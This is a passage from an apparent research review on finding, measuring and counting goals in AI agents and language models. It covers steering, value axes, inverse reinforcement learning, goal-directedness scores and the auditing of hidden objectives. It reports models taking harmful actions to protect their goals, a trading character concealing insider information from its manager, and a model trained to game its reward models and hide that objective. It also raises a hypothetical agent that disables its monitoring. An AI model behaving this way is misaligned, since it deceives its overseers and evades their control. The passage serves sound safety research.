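When the model called a tool instead of describing an action, the first factor fell slightly, from 91.7% to 86.9%, and the second rose from 52.1% to 84.9%, so the tool format changed what the model chose. In the hardest mailbox, 84% of runs ended with neither harm nor refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager give this as the main reason for the 2.8% harm rate, but it can't be the whole reason, because only about one in six of the remaining runs was harmful. If every run had ended in harm or refusal in the same proportions, the harm rate would have been around 17%, still well below the 45.3% in the mailbox where the prompt pointed out the harmful option.

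These results come from the outputs of one model. The researchers didn't look for importance or severity in the activations, so the two scales measure preference, and nobody has shown that either corresponds to a drive inside the network.

### A character's payoff against the model's score

When a language model plays a character, the character's goal may compete with a goal given to the model itself. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The character is a trading system called Alpha that has traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Its manager then asks whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the answer "No", which conceals the tip.

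The prompt explained that Alpha and its gains were fictional and that the experiment scored the model's own performance separately. In some versions, concealing the tip preserved Alpha's gains but lowered the model's score. Both payoffs shifted the answers, but the model's score had a larger effect. It shifted Gemma's answers by about 6 percentage points and Qwen's by about 11, while Alpha's gains shifted them by about 1 and 3 points. When the payoffs conflicted directly, the answers moved towards the option that raised the model's score, by about 5 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen.

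Neither objective eliminated the other's effect, but the ranking is weak evidence of dominance. Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory and notes that the stakes had no common unit and that the models represented the character's payoff less reliably. A larger gain for Alpha or a smaller score for the model might therefore have reversed the order. Varying both amounts to find an indifference point would show how many points of score a given gain for Alpha is worth.

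A researcher who labels an influence by the goal named in the prompt can also measure the dominance of something else by mistake. In an earlier step of the same study, Shkolnikov told the model that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns. If the model had adopted that objective, the instruction should have increased concealment when concealing preserved the gains and reduced it when concealing forfeited them. Instead, it increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen under positively worded questions. Although the payoff manipulation in this comparison failed some of its checks, the instruction may have worked by evoking a character, such as a ruthless trader, rather than by supplying a goal.

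### Do separate goals feed one value signal?

A network can settle conflicts between goals without converting them all into one internal quantity. In the Sokoban agent, channels for rival routes suppress each other directly, and a search for a mechanism that compares the values of whole plans found none. A common quantity would make goals easier to compare, because researchers could measure how much each option adds to it.

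Language models contain directions in their activations that behave somewhat like a general preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's choices between pairs of tasks to fit a utility to each of several thousand tasks, in 14 topics such as maths and fiction. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B predicts these utilities, and steering along the probe's direction changes which tasks the models choose. One direction therefore covers many kinds of task, but this is because the probe was trained on a single utility scale.

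Overlap between values can also be a fault. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences for morality, grammar and the price of an object mentioned in passing. They constructed the sentences so that these qualities varied independently. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. That model's price ratings correlated more with the sentence's morality (0.73) than with the object's actual price (0.24), so it tended to give a watch a lower price when the sentence described a crime.

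The influence ran mostly one way: moral content changed the ratings of grammar and price, but the moral ratings stayed accurate. Removing the moral direction had no reliable effect even on moral judgements, so the researchers reversed the activations along it, and the models' ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. A signal shared equally by all three values would have disturbed the moral ratings too. This looks more like one kind of value influencing the others, though rating sentences is quite different from having goals.

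Berg and Kaiser tested whether a signal attached to an option can change a later choice. A model wrote about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", in six turns each, without steering. The researchers then had it process the same text again and steered it only during the turns about one zone. When the model chose between the zones, the steering was off and the text was identical to the unsteered version. Only the key-value cache differed, which stores the results of earlier processing that a transformer uses as it continues.

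Berg and Kaiser found that in five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the zone and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In the OLMo-2-32B family, the effect was nearly absent before the model learned to act as an assistant. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour one response in a pair over the other.

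The effect was about as large when the text described somebody else's visit to the zone. The model seems to store that the place is good, rather than that its own visit felt good. A common value signal requires roughly this kind of label, one that can apply to any option. But the researchers supplied the signal, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's ordinary goals produce it.

### The value axis

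In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B that the model's own progress produces. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player discovers the rule. In the next paragraph, the researchers subtracted the average activations before the word or mark that meets the criterion from the average after it. The resulting direction, the value axis, separated activations before that point from those after it on 25 criteria they hadn't used to build it, with an AUC above 0.95.

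The axis also affects the model's behaviour outside the game. On competition maths problems, steering upwards made the model more likely to predict that its partial solution would be correct, and less likely to write "Wait" and change its approach. Steering downwards had the opposite effect. On programming problems, steering upwards produced shorter code with fewer comments, while steering downwards produced long, rambling explanations.

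The researchers then used DPO to give the model new preferences, training 50 versions of it to each pick one word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. The trained models picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest on the value axis rose from 21%, about chance, to 36.2%, with increases in 44 of the 50 models. As a side effect, models wrote fewer comments when they had to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, much as under upward steering.

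Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as tracking the model's confidence in what it is doing, rather than how much it wants something. The evidence favours their interpretation. If training had made the model want the word, and the axis measured that, the signal should be present before the choice and influence it. But the rise occurred when the word appeared in the model's own answer. In a comparison on ten of the trained models, the preferred word's rate went from 24.1% to 35.9% in the answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's list, where the model still had to choose. Steering an option upwards in the list also didn't make the original model pick it more often.

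The gap between 88% and 36.2% also suggests that the axis doesn't determine the choice. If it did, the chosen word would usually have the highest value on the axis, but in most trials it didn't.

A second direction is a better candidate for representing wanting. The researchers built this "boundary axis" by comparing the paragraph in which the player first meets the criterion with the next paragraph, which comes after the first positive feedback. Steering an option along the axis raised the option's selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. After DPO, the preferred word ranked higher on the axis both in the list and in the answer. The researchers suggest that the axis encodes how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn approval. The effect is modest and was measured on ten words in one small model.

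Identifying the dominant goal requires distinguishing how confident an agent is of reaching a goal from how much it wants that goal. Suppose an agent can pursue a prize worth 1 with a 90% chance of success, or a prize worth 10 with a 30% chance. Confidence is higher for the first (0.9 against 0.3), but expected value is higher for the second (3 against 0.9). A monitor that treated confidence as desire would identify the wrong goal. Varying the chance of success and the size of the prize separately would show whether a direction tracks confidence or desire, but the experiments on the value axis mostly varied success.

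*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes a similar signal, found by training language models in a maze with neutral symbols and comparing rewarded runs with punished ones. The paper interprets the signal as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. This signal, too, could be high whichever goal the agent was pursuing.

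### Steering directions and the map of human values

If goals share directions, strengthening one will also change others, and an edit meant to promote one goal may reverse the agent's choice by weakening a competing goal instead. Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of human values predicts which values should move together. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and concern for all people, close together and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, far apart.

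*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) computed a steering direction for each of 20 values and compared the angles between these directions with the angles between the values on the circle. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart on the circle, so their directions should have a cosine similarity of cos 18°, or 0.95, while those of opposite values should have a similarity of −1. Agreement is measured as the rank correlation between predicted and actual similarities over all pairs.

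In Qwen3.5-9B before instruction tuning, the best method scored 0.51. It is one of a group that compares activations on texts that express a value with activations on texts that don't. Methods that adjust a direction until the model's outputs change as desired scored between 0.03 and 0.12, even though they steered the outputs about as well. The directions with better geometry also had more predictable side effects, strengthening compatible values and weakening opposed ones.

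Edit size can be a misleading measure of which goal dominates. Two directions can both make a model sound more ambitious, but one of them may also suppress its concern for others. The size of the edit needed to reverse a choice between ambition and concern for others could then depend on which direction is used, even though the model is the same.

It is much less certain that the circle describes the model's own values, because a model that had only learned how people write about benevolence and power would also place them far apart. The fit fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after instruction tuning, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant with more settled behaviour. One might expect this drop if the circle mainly reflects human writing, though tuning could also have rearranged real values.

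### Perhaps no goal is in charge

All these measures assume that when an agent does something unwanted, some goal explains it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how often failures are simply inconsistent. They run the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the results around their own average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 (the same mistake every time) to 1 (mistakes with no consistent direction). Suppose an agent should stop at square 10 of a corridor:

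| Squares where it stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even within a single question, where longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. Larger models erred more consistently on easy questions but slightly less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

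The blogger RobertM sharply criticized this conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointing out that the measure is a ratio, so a model that almost never fails can still score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers conceded in reply that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher still defended the paper, arguing that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. RobertM argued to another commenter that such a model could look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

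*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length, suggesting that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the questions would make longer attempts less consistent, whichever model answered them. The researchers also note that they needed tasks with a known correct result, which excludes the open-ended situations where a hidden goal would matter most.

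Error-incoherence can also fail to distinguish an agent with several goals from an aimless one. The agent in the last row of the table would score 1 if it wandered aimlessly, or if it had one goal at square 6 and another at square 14 and competently pursued each about half the time. The invented mouse would look like this at its indifference point, but far more consistent in mazes where the cheese was 5 steps away. A commenter on RobertM's post raised the related case of a player who randomises because that is the best strategy.

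Looking at where individual runs end, and not only at their average, would help distinguish an agent with no dominant goal from one with two competing goals. The first should fail in many different ways and often abandon a route halfway. The second should finish most runs at one of two places, and steering along either goal's direction should change how often it finishes at each.

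## Can the number of goals be counted?

If an agent's runs keep ending at one of two places, it may have two goals, or it may have a single goal with credit for reaching either place. Both kinds of agent could behave in exactly the same way.

### One goal or two?

Suppose a maze agent's episode ends when it reaches either the cheese or the corner. The corner is worth 1 to the agent and the cheese 0.6, and each step of delay multiplies these values by a discount of 0.9. The corner is 10 steps away, so going there is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. The value of going to the cheese depends on how far away it is:

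| Steps to the cheese | Value of going to the cheese | Value of going to the corner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.349 | cheese |
| 6 | 0.319 | 0.349 | corner |

One observer might say the agent has two goals and a switch: it pursues the cheese when it is within 5 steps of it, and the corner otherwise. Another might say it has one utility with two terms, 0.6 for the cheese and 1 for the corner, and maximises the discounted total. In these mazes, both descriptions predict the same choice every time.

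Moving the corner can rule out a particular switch, but it can't rule out the two-goal description. If the corner is 20 steps away and the cheese is 8, the utility is higher for the cheese (0.258 against 0.122), while the switch still sends the agent to the corner. An observer who sees the agent take the cheese can change the switch to "pursue the cheese when it is at least 5 steps closer than the corner", which agrees with the utility at every pair of distances. More generally, some switch between two goals can reproduce any choices that a utility with two terms produces.

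The agent's choices don't determine the two values either. With a discount of 0.9, any value for the cheese between about 0.591 and 0.656 leads to the same choices at all distances. A value of 0.35 with a discount of 0.8 also leads to those choices.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If R lists the reward for arriving at each state, a policy π is optimal when, for every action a,

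(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards the agent will collect from each state onwards if it follows the policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent can't gain by taking some other action once and then going back to its policy.

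Inequalities like these usually allow a whole region of possible rewards. The region always includes R = 0, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two parts. The representational part arises because multiplying all the rewards by 2, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the agent's behaviour in any environment. (Adding an amount has no effect on behaviour in their setting because the agent never stops acting. In the maze, an extra reward for every step could give the agent a reason not to end the episode.) The experimental part arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment under study but different behaviour in another.

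An observer who can choose the environments can remove the experimental part. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can recover any non-constant reward function, up to scale and shift, from a small number of experiments. In the maze, the observer could offer the agent a choice between cheese one step away and a gamble one step away, which leads to the corner with probability p and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. The agent prefers the gamble when p is above 0.6, so the cheese is worth 0.6 times as much to it as the corner. The discount doesn't affect this ratio, because both options are equally close.

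Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found another way to resolve the ambiguity for agents that get a bonus for keeping their actions random. The observer watches agents pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

All these methods need a model of how the agent's rewards lead to its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this relationship is practically impossible to model fully for people, and that a wrong model can lead to the wrong inferred reward. An observer who assumed a discount of 0.9 when the maze agent's was 0.8 would infer from its ordinary choices that the cheese was worth about 0.6 instead of 0.35.

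Arghal and colleagues list the assumptions behind experiments like Amin and Singh's. The agent must see its whole environment, maximise a utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that behaviour reveals less about an agent's goals when the agent's picture of its environment is inaccurate.

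Even if we recovered the reward function perfectly, we couldn't determine from it how many goals the agent has. Suppose the experiments showed that the corner is worth 1, the cheese 0.6 and everything else 0. We could fairly describe those numbers as either "one utility with two terms" or "two goals of unequal strength".

### What interventions could add

The two descriptions suggest different mechanisms, which an intervention could tell apart. One network might contain a switch that compares the distances and activates either a routine for finding the cheese or a separate routine for finding the corner. Another might compute a value for each destination and steer the agent towards the one with the higher value.

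When the cheese is 2 steps away, both networks send the agent to it. If a researcher disables the cheese routine in the first network, the trigger still switches control to that routine, and the agent wanders. If the researcher sets the cheese's value to zero in the second network, the agent goes to the corner. With the corner 10 steps away, raising the cheese's value from 0.6 to 0.8 in the second network would make the agent go for cheese up to 7 steps away instead of 5. The first network has no such value, but a researcher could imitate the effect by changing the trigger.

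Such experiments have to pass the usual tests for an intervention, and nobody has run this comparison on the cheese-seeking mouse. The result would show how the network chooses, but it wouldn't by itself determine how many goals the network has. The second network, for instance, has one comparison and two values that a researcher can edit separately. Someone studying how it decides might count one goal, while someone trying to stop it from taking cheese might count two.

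### Numbers that researchers put in

Counting the goals in the activations directly does not necessarily avoid this problem, because many methods return a number that the researcher supplied.

Researchers choose how many classes a probe has. A probe for the key collector's current target might have four labels, for the three keys and the gem. Researchers could also use the same activations to train a probe with two labels, "key" and "gem", or one with eight, which also records whether the target is on the left or the right. All three probes might be accurate, so accuracy wouldn't show whether the agent has two, four or eight goals.

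Counting directions instead of labels doesn't help much. If a layer encodes four targets as levels along one direction, the count could be one direction or four targets. If the layer encodes the same targets as the corners of a square, they vary along two directions. If each target has its own unit, and only the current target's unit is on, they vary along three, because the values of any three units determine the fourth. The agent might behave identically in all these cases.

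A method from February 2026 shows how the same issue arises when a language model does the searching. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, wanted to describe in plain language what a reward signal had trained a model to do. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses copies of the model saved at several points in training. It works in rounds:

1. It takes 100 random prompts and keeps the 25 for which the objectives found so far explain the reward worst.
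2. It shows another language model, the proposer, how the responses to these prompts changed during training, and asks which objectives the trained model seems to be optimising for.
3. It selects the proposed objective that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward.
4. It keeps this objective if language-model judges can score it consistently from its description, and if the scores follow a predictable trend over training.

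The proposer's prompt specifies how many objectives to suggest at a time. In the main experiments, the researchers asked for two per batch of three prompts, because two had worked better than one by giving the method more candidates to choose from. The user also separately sets the size of the final list, k, and the method stops when it has k objectives.

For users who don't know what k should be, Chen and colleagues recommend an "elbow method". The user adds objectives one at a time and stops when the next one reduces the error by less than a chosen threshold or means much the same as one already on the list. This is sensible, but the user still has to choose the threshold and decide when two descriptions mean the same thing.

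In a controlled test, the researchers built a reward from three known objectives and let the method continue after it had found three. The first three objectives it found closely matched the real ones, and the last two were related or narrower versions. The procedure doesn't mark where the real objectives end and the variations begin, though a user watching the error might have noticed.

The list of objectives also changes from run to run. In one case study, researchers trained a small model with a reward meant to encourage helpfulness. Four trials of the method returned three, two, three and three objectives. Some form of "more detail" appeared in all four, but the rest varied. According to one trial, training made the model more permissive about illegal or unethical acts, while according to another, it reduced explicit endorsement of illegal activities.

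Despite these disagreements, models trained on the discovered objectives consistently earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on that reward itself. But several different lists of objectives can approximate one reward well, just as several values for the cheese fit the maze agent's choices. A user who keeps only the objectives with the largest weights could also miss the important one. In the trial that found increased permissiveness, that objective had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice and 0.27 for length, though it was the only one of the three that would worry a safety researcher.

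The method uses the model's outputs to describe what the reward encourages. It doesn't look for objectives in the activations, so even a correct list of three things the reward encourages wouldn't show that the trained model has three drives.

### Scoring an agent for goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points to each possible goal, then count the goals that score well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

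To make predictions from a utility function U, they need to allow for agents that pursue it imperfectly. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of policies π_β, where β sets how reliably the policy picks better actions. With a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the action's expected utility. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the best possible one. The score of a policy π is

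MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(action | state) − log(1/n)) ],

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better the utility predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives it an 80% chance of doing so. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and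 actions. An agent that makes ten choices among four directions can score up to 13.9, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, which is useful because the units are arbitrary. Reversing the utility also leaves it unchanged. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for "get the cheese", because the measure tests whether the outcome could be an accident. The researchers mention that putting a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than chance would fix this.

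Several utilities can score well for the same agent, which makes the measure hard to use for counting. In the cheese-and-corner example, every value for the cheese between 0.591 and 0.656 makes the agent's choices uniquely best, so each gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues found another case in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They varied the region's length from one to four squares. As it grew, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger region is easier and so is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility that best explained the behaviour. The optimal agent always heads for the nearest squares of the region, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does.

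Steps on the way to a goal can also score as goals. Suppose an agent can affect a gate only by moving a lever. The researchers prove that in such cases the agent scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the lever as towards the gate. An agent with one long-term goal may therefore get high scores for many intermediate outcomes, and counting each high score as a separate goal would overstate how many goals it has.

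MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the utility can depend on the actions themselves, any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score just for doing what it does. An agent may also score low because the chosen variables leave out the outcome it pursues. They suggest applying the measure to utilities defined over a network's hidden states, which would cover more than behaviour, but they haven't tried this yet.

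### A classifier for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy might have come about. One is to draw a policy completely at random. The other is to draw a random reward function and find a policy that is good at earning it. Their score is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | drawn through a reward) / P(π | drawn at random).

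They estimate it by generating many policies of each kind, in equal numbers, and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, then G = p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4, and a score of 1 means the policy fits both origins equally well. In another version, they compare policies for sparse rewards, which are nonzero in only a few states, with policies for rewards spread over every state. They expect sparse rewards to require planning further ahead.

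For language models, the researchers compared training methods instead of policies. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, some with feedback on one or ten random tokens of each text (sparse) and others with feedback on every token (dense). They then trained a classifier to tell sparse from dense training using the models' activations. On models trained with a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token and then dense training. It also labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which gives feedback once per text, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

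The activations reflect how the model was trained, but that doesn't show that the model has a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting something else about the fine-tuning, and one of their checks in a simpler setting supports this concern. They took policies for a game in which a taxi delivers passengers and changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier's score should have dropped, but it stayed about the same. The classifier seems to have learned to measure how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is.

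The measure is also of little use for counting goals. A policy scores higher when it is nearly optimal for a larger share of possible rewards, so a high score is compatible with many goals and can't be used to identify one.

### Is there a number to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

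Some of their objections are technical. For instance, MEG gives a cheese-seeking mouse a score of 0 in a maze with no cheese, because no route is better than any other and the mouse's behaviour looks the same as wandering. This is a limited problem, since MacDermott and colleagues already treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

Their objection about granularity matters more for counting. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. Adding a condition to any goal makes a slightly different goal, and there's no general rule for when to count it separately. An agent that collects three keys of different colours has one goal if the goal is "collect keys", and three if each colour is a separate goal. Researchers can test some of these distinctions, for example by swapping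 one cheese for another, but the number of possible distinctions is unlimited.

Another objection is that the same goal can be implemented in very different ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Two networks might both seek cheese while sharing no recognisable internal pattern, and a single network might contain several mechanisms for seeking it. Counting each cheese-tracking channel in the mouse as a mechanism would give at least 11 for the cheese goal alone, without including any for the corner goal.

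Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow and reliably find cheese, without representing cheese at all. Whether "cheese" or "yellow things" is the right name for its goal then depends partly on what its surroundings contain. They cite research in which the brains of real mice represented progress through a task and didn't need to represent the goal explicitly. A search for a representation of the goal could therefore find nothing, even in an animal that reaches its goal every time.

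To support their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task used points drawn from a different pair of bell-shaped clusters. They then trained probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a meaningful result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, and that most pairs of goals are implemented in so many ways that the two goals become indistinguishable.

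The experiment is a poor test of that conclusion. The networks classify points and don't act, so they have "goals" only in a loose sense. The probe also read raw weights, whereas nearly all studies of agents probe activations produced by particular inputs. If a network has a hidden layer, shuffling its hidden units moves the weights to new positions but leaves the outputs unchanged. As with the thermostat, rescaling the weights can also leave the behaviour unchanged. A probe that reads weights position by position has to learn to ignore these differences from at most 1,000 examples.

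If the tasks call for different answers to some inputs, the weights must have contained information about which task the network had learned. A network's weights determine its outputs, so anyone could identify the task by running the network on a few of those inputs. Multiplying the layers of a linear network together would also reveal the boundary it draws between the classes. The result shows that one obvious way of reading a goal from weights can fail completely even when the weights contain that information. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that their choice of probe may explain the failure, though they think the similar failure of the non-linear probes points to a deeper problem.

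Their arguments about granularity and naming don't depend on the experiment and are harder to answer. But they oppose measurement less than their title suggests, and accept that these measures may be useful in suitable settings, as long as researchers are clear about the assumptions behind them.

### Counting for a purpose

Even if the number of goals depends on how an observer describes the agent, the count can still be useful once the observer has said what it is for. For safety work, one reasonable definition is the smallest number of separately editable drives needed to predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. Two drives are separately editable if a researcher can weaken either one without much affecting the other.

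Here is an invented example. An agent can go to cheese, a blue key or a green key. Researchers offer it one object at a time and record how often it goes there, before and after two edits to its activations:

| Edit | Cheese | Blue key | Green key |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| edit 1 | 12% | 93% | 94% |
| edit 2 | 94% | 15% | 11% |

Edit 1 changes the agent's behaviour only towards the cheese, and edit 2 changes it towards both keys. If no edit can change its behaviour towards one key without the other, the researchers provisionally count two drives, one towards cheese and one towards keys. They then use this description to predict how the agent will behave in new situations, such as in mazes with both cheese and a key, or after both edits at once. If the predictions are accurate, the description doesn't need a third drive. It may need one if the agent turns out to prefer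 green keys near green doors.

This answers part of the objection about granularity. Blue and green keys are different goals only if treating them differently improves the predictions or the edits. Multiple realisability also becomes less of a problem, because the definition counts goals by their effects. If 11 channels have to change together to stop a mouse from seeking cheese, they make up one drive, and another network can implement the same drive differently. The name of the drive remains open to dispute. Offering the mouse yellow objects that aren't cheese would help, but the researchers would still be choosing among the names they had thought of.

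In real networks, the definition gives different answers from a count of labels. The cheese-seeking mouse probably has two drives, since the cheese and corner edits worked together without interfering, though the evidence for the corner is weaker. In the key collector, the most convincing edits changed a shared map of places to visit. No one has yet found an edit that weakens the pull of only one colour of key, so there is better evidence for one shared drive than for four.

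In the reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, ablating shared neurons damaged both objectives, so a researcher with no better tool would count one goal. Finer edits, along directions instead of whole neurons, might separate the two. A failure to separate two goals may therefore reflect the limits of the available tools, and the count can rise as the tools improve.

The right number also depends on how much accuracy the purpose requires. Jaipersaud and Creager's two scales, importance and severity, are enough for a rough forecast of whether a language model will do harm to protect its goal. Separate effects for each of the 14 goals and 18 harms fitted the model's choices better, and would be more useful to someone who needs to know about one particular harm. But the 2 scales and the 32 separate effects describe only the model's answers, so neither number is a count of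 its drives.

Choosing the smallest adequate number of goals risks leaving out a drive that is rarely active but important. Suppose a drive affects the agent's behaviour in one situation out of 1,000. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy of the predictions by at most 0.1 percentage points, so almost any rule that favours short lists will drop it. But if the agent disables its monitoring in that one situation, that drive matters most. Researchers counting goals for safety purposes should therefore weight mistakes by how much harm they could do, and report the range of situations and the edits they used to get the count.

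## Can investigators find a goal that a model conceals?

A drive that matters in one situation out of 1,000 is hard to find even in a model that describes itself honestly. A model can also have a hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues but does not admit to when asked. To test methods for finding hidden objectives, some researchers implant one in a model and score each method by whether it finds the implanted objective. This is called a positive control, because the researchers already know the right answer.

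### A model that plays to its grader

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, reported a contest of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when users would object. ("Believed" means here that the model states the claim when asked about it directly and acts in line with it.)

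The researchers first trained the model to predict the text of invented documents about a University of Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models make 52 systematic errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and underrating advice to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and held out the other five. One of the 47 was a supposed tendency to underrate answers admitting that flaws in reward models might affect a model's behaviour, so learning the objective included learning to conceal it. The researchers also trained the model on prompts designed to expose the objective.

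The model exploited the five held-out errors more often as the second stage went on, which would not be expected if training had produced only 47 separate habits. Another test used errors that appeared nowhere in training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to code formatting even where it serves no purpose, and then answered a question about a different article. The researchers measured how often the answer contained needless code formatting and subtracted the rate for articles that described the preferences of someone else, such as mathematicians. The difference was close to zero before the second stage and rose during it. When the researchers left the invented documents out of training, the model showed much less of this behaviour, so the objective seems to depend on what the model learned from the documents.

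This is good behavioural evidence of a general objective. Marks and colleagues don't require the model to represent the objective internally or to have no other objectives.

### Four teams

Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. After an open-ended search, they had to explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself and list related behaviours. This habit was one of the five held-out errors. A correct report had to trace it to errors the model had learned about and identify more than 90% of them.

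| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours with anyone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, SAEs | an SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, training data, SAEs | prefilled answers and SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights, training data, no SAEs | prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | the model's answers only | did not find it | over 14 | over 70 |

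The hours for the three successful teams are the time they took to discover that the model had learned about errors in reward models. The rest was easy, because the model would list the errors when asked about them.

Team 1's only researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was also active on the invented documents. Those documents made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data provided.

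Team 2 started by talking to the model and listing its odd habits. It found an SAE feature that was active when the model suddenly showed one of them, such as adding a film recommendation. A similar feature led the team to 44 training examples that still contained a tag for private notes, which the organisers had meant to delete. The team then began the model's answers with this tag and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling, which revealed more habits. When the team gave the model a list of the habits, the eighth most active feature was one for errors in reward models.

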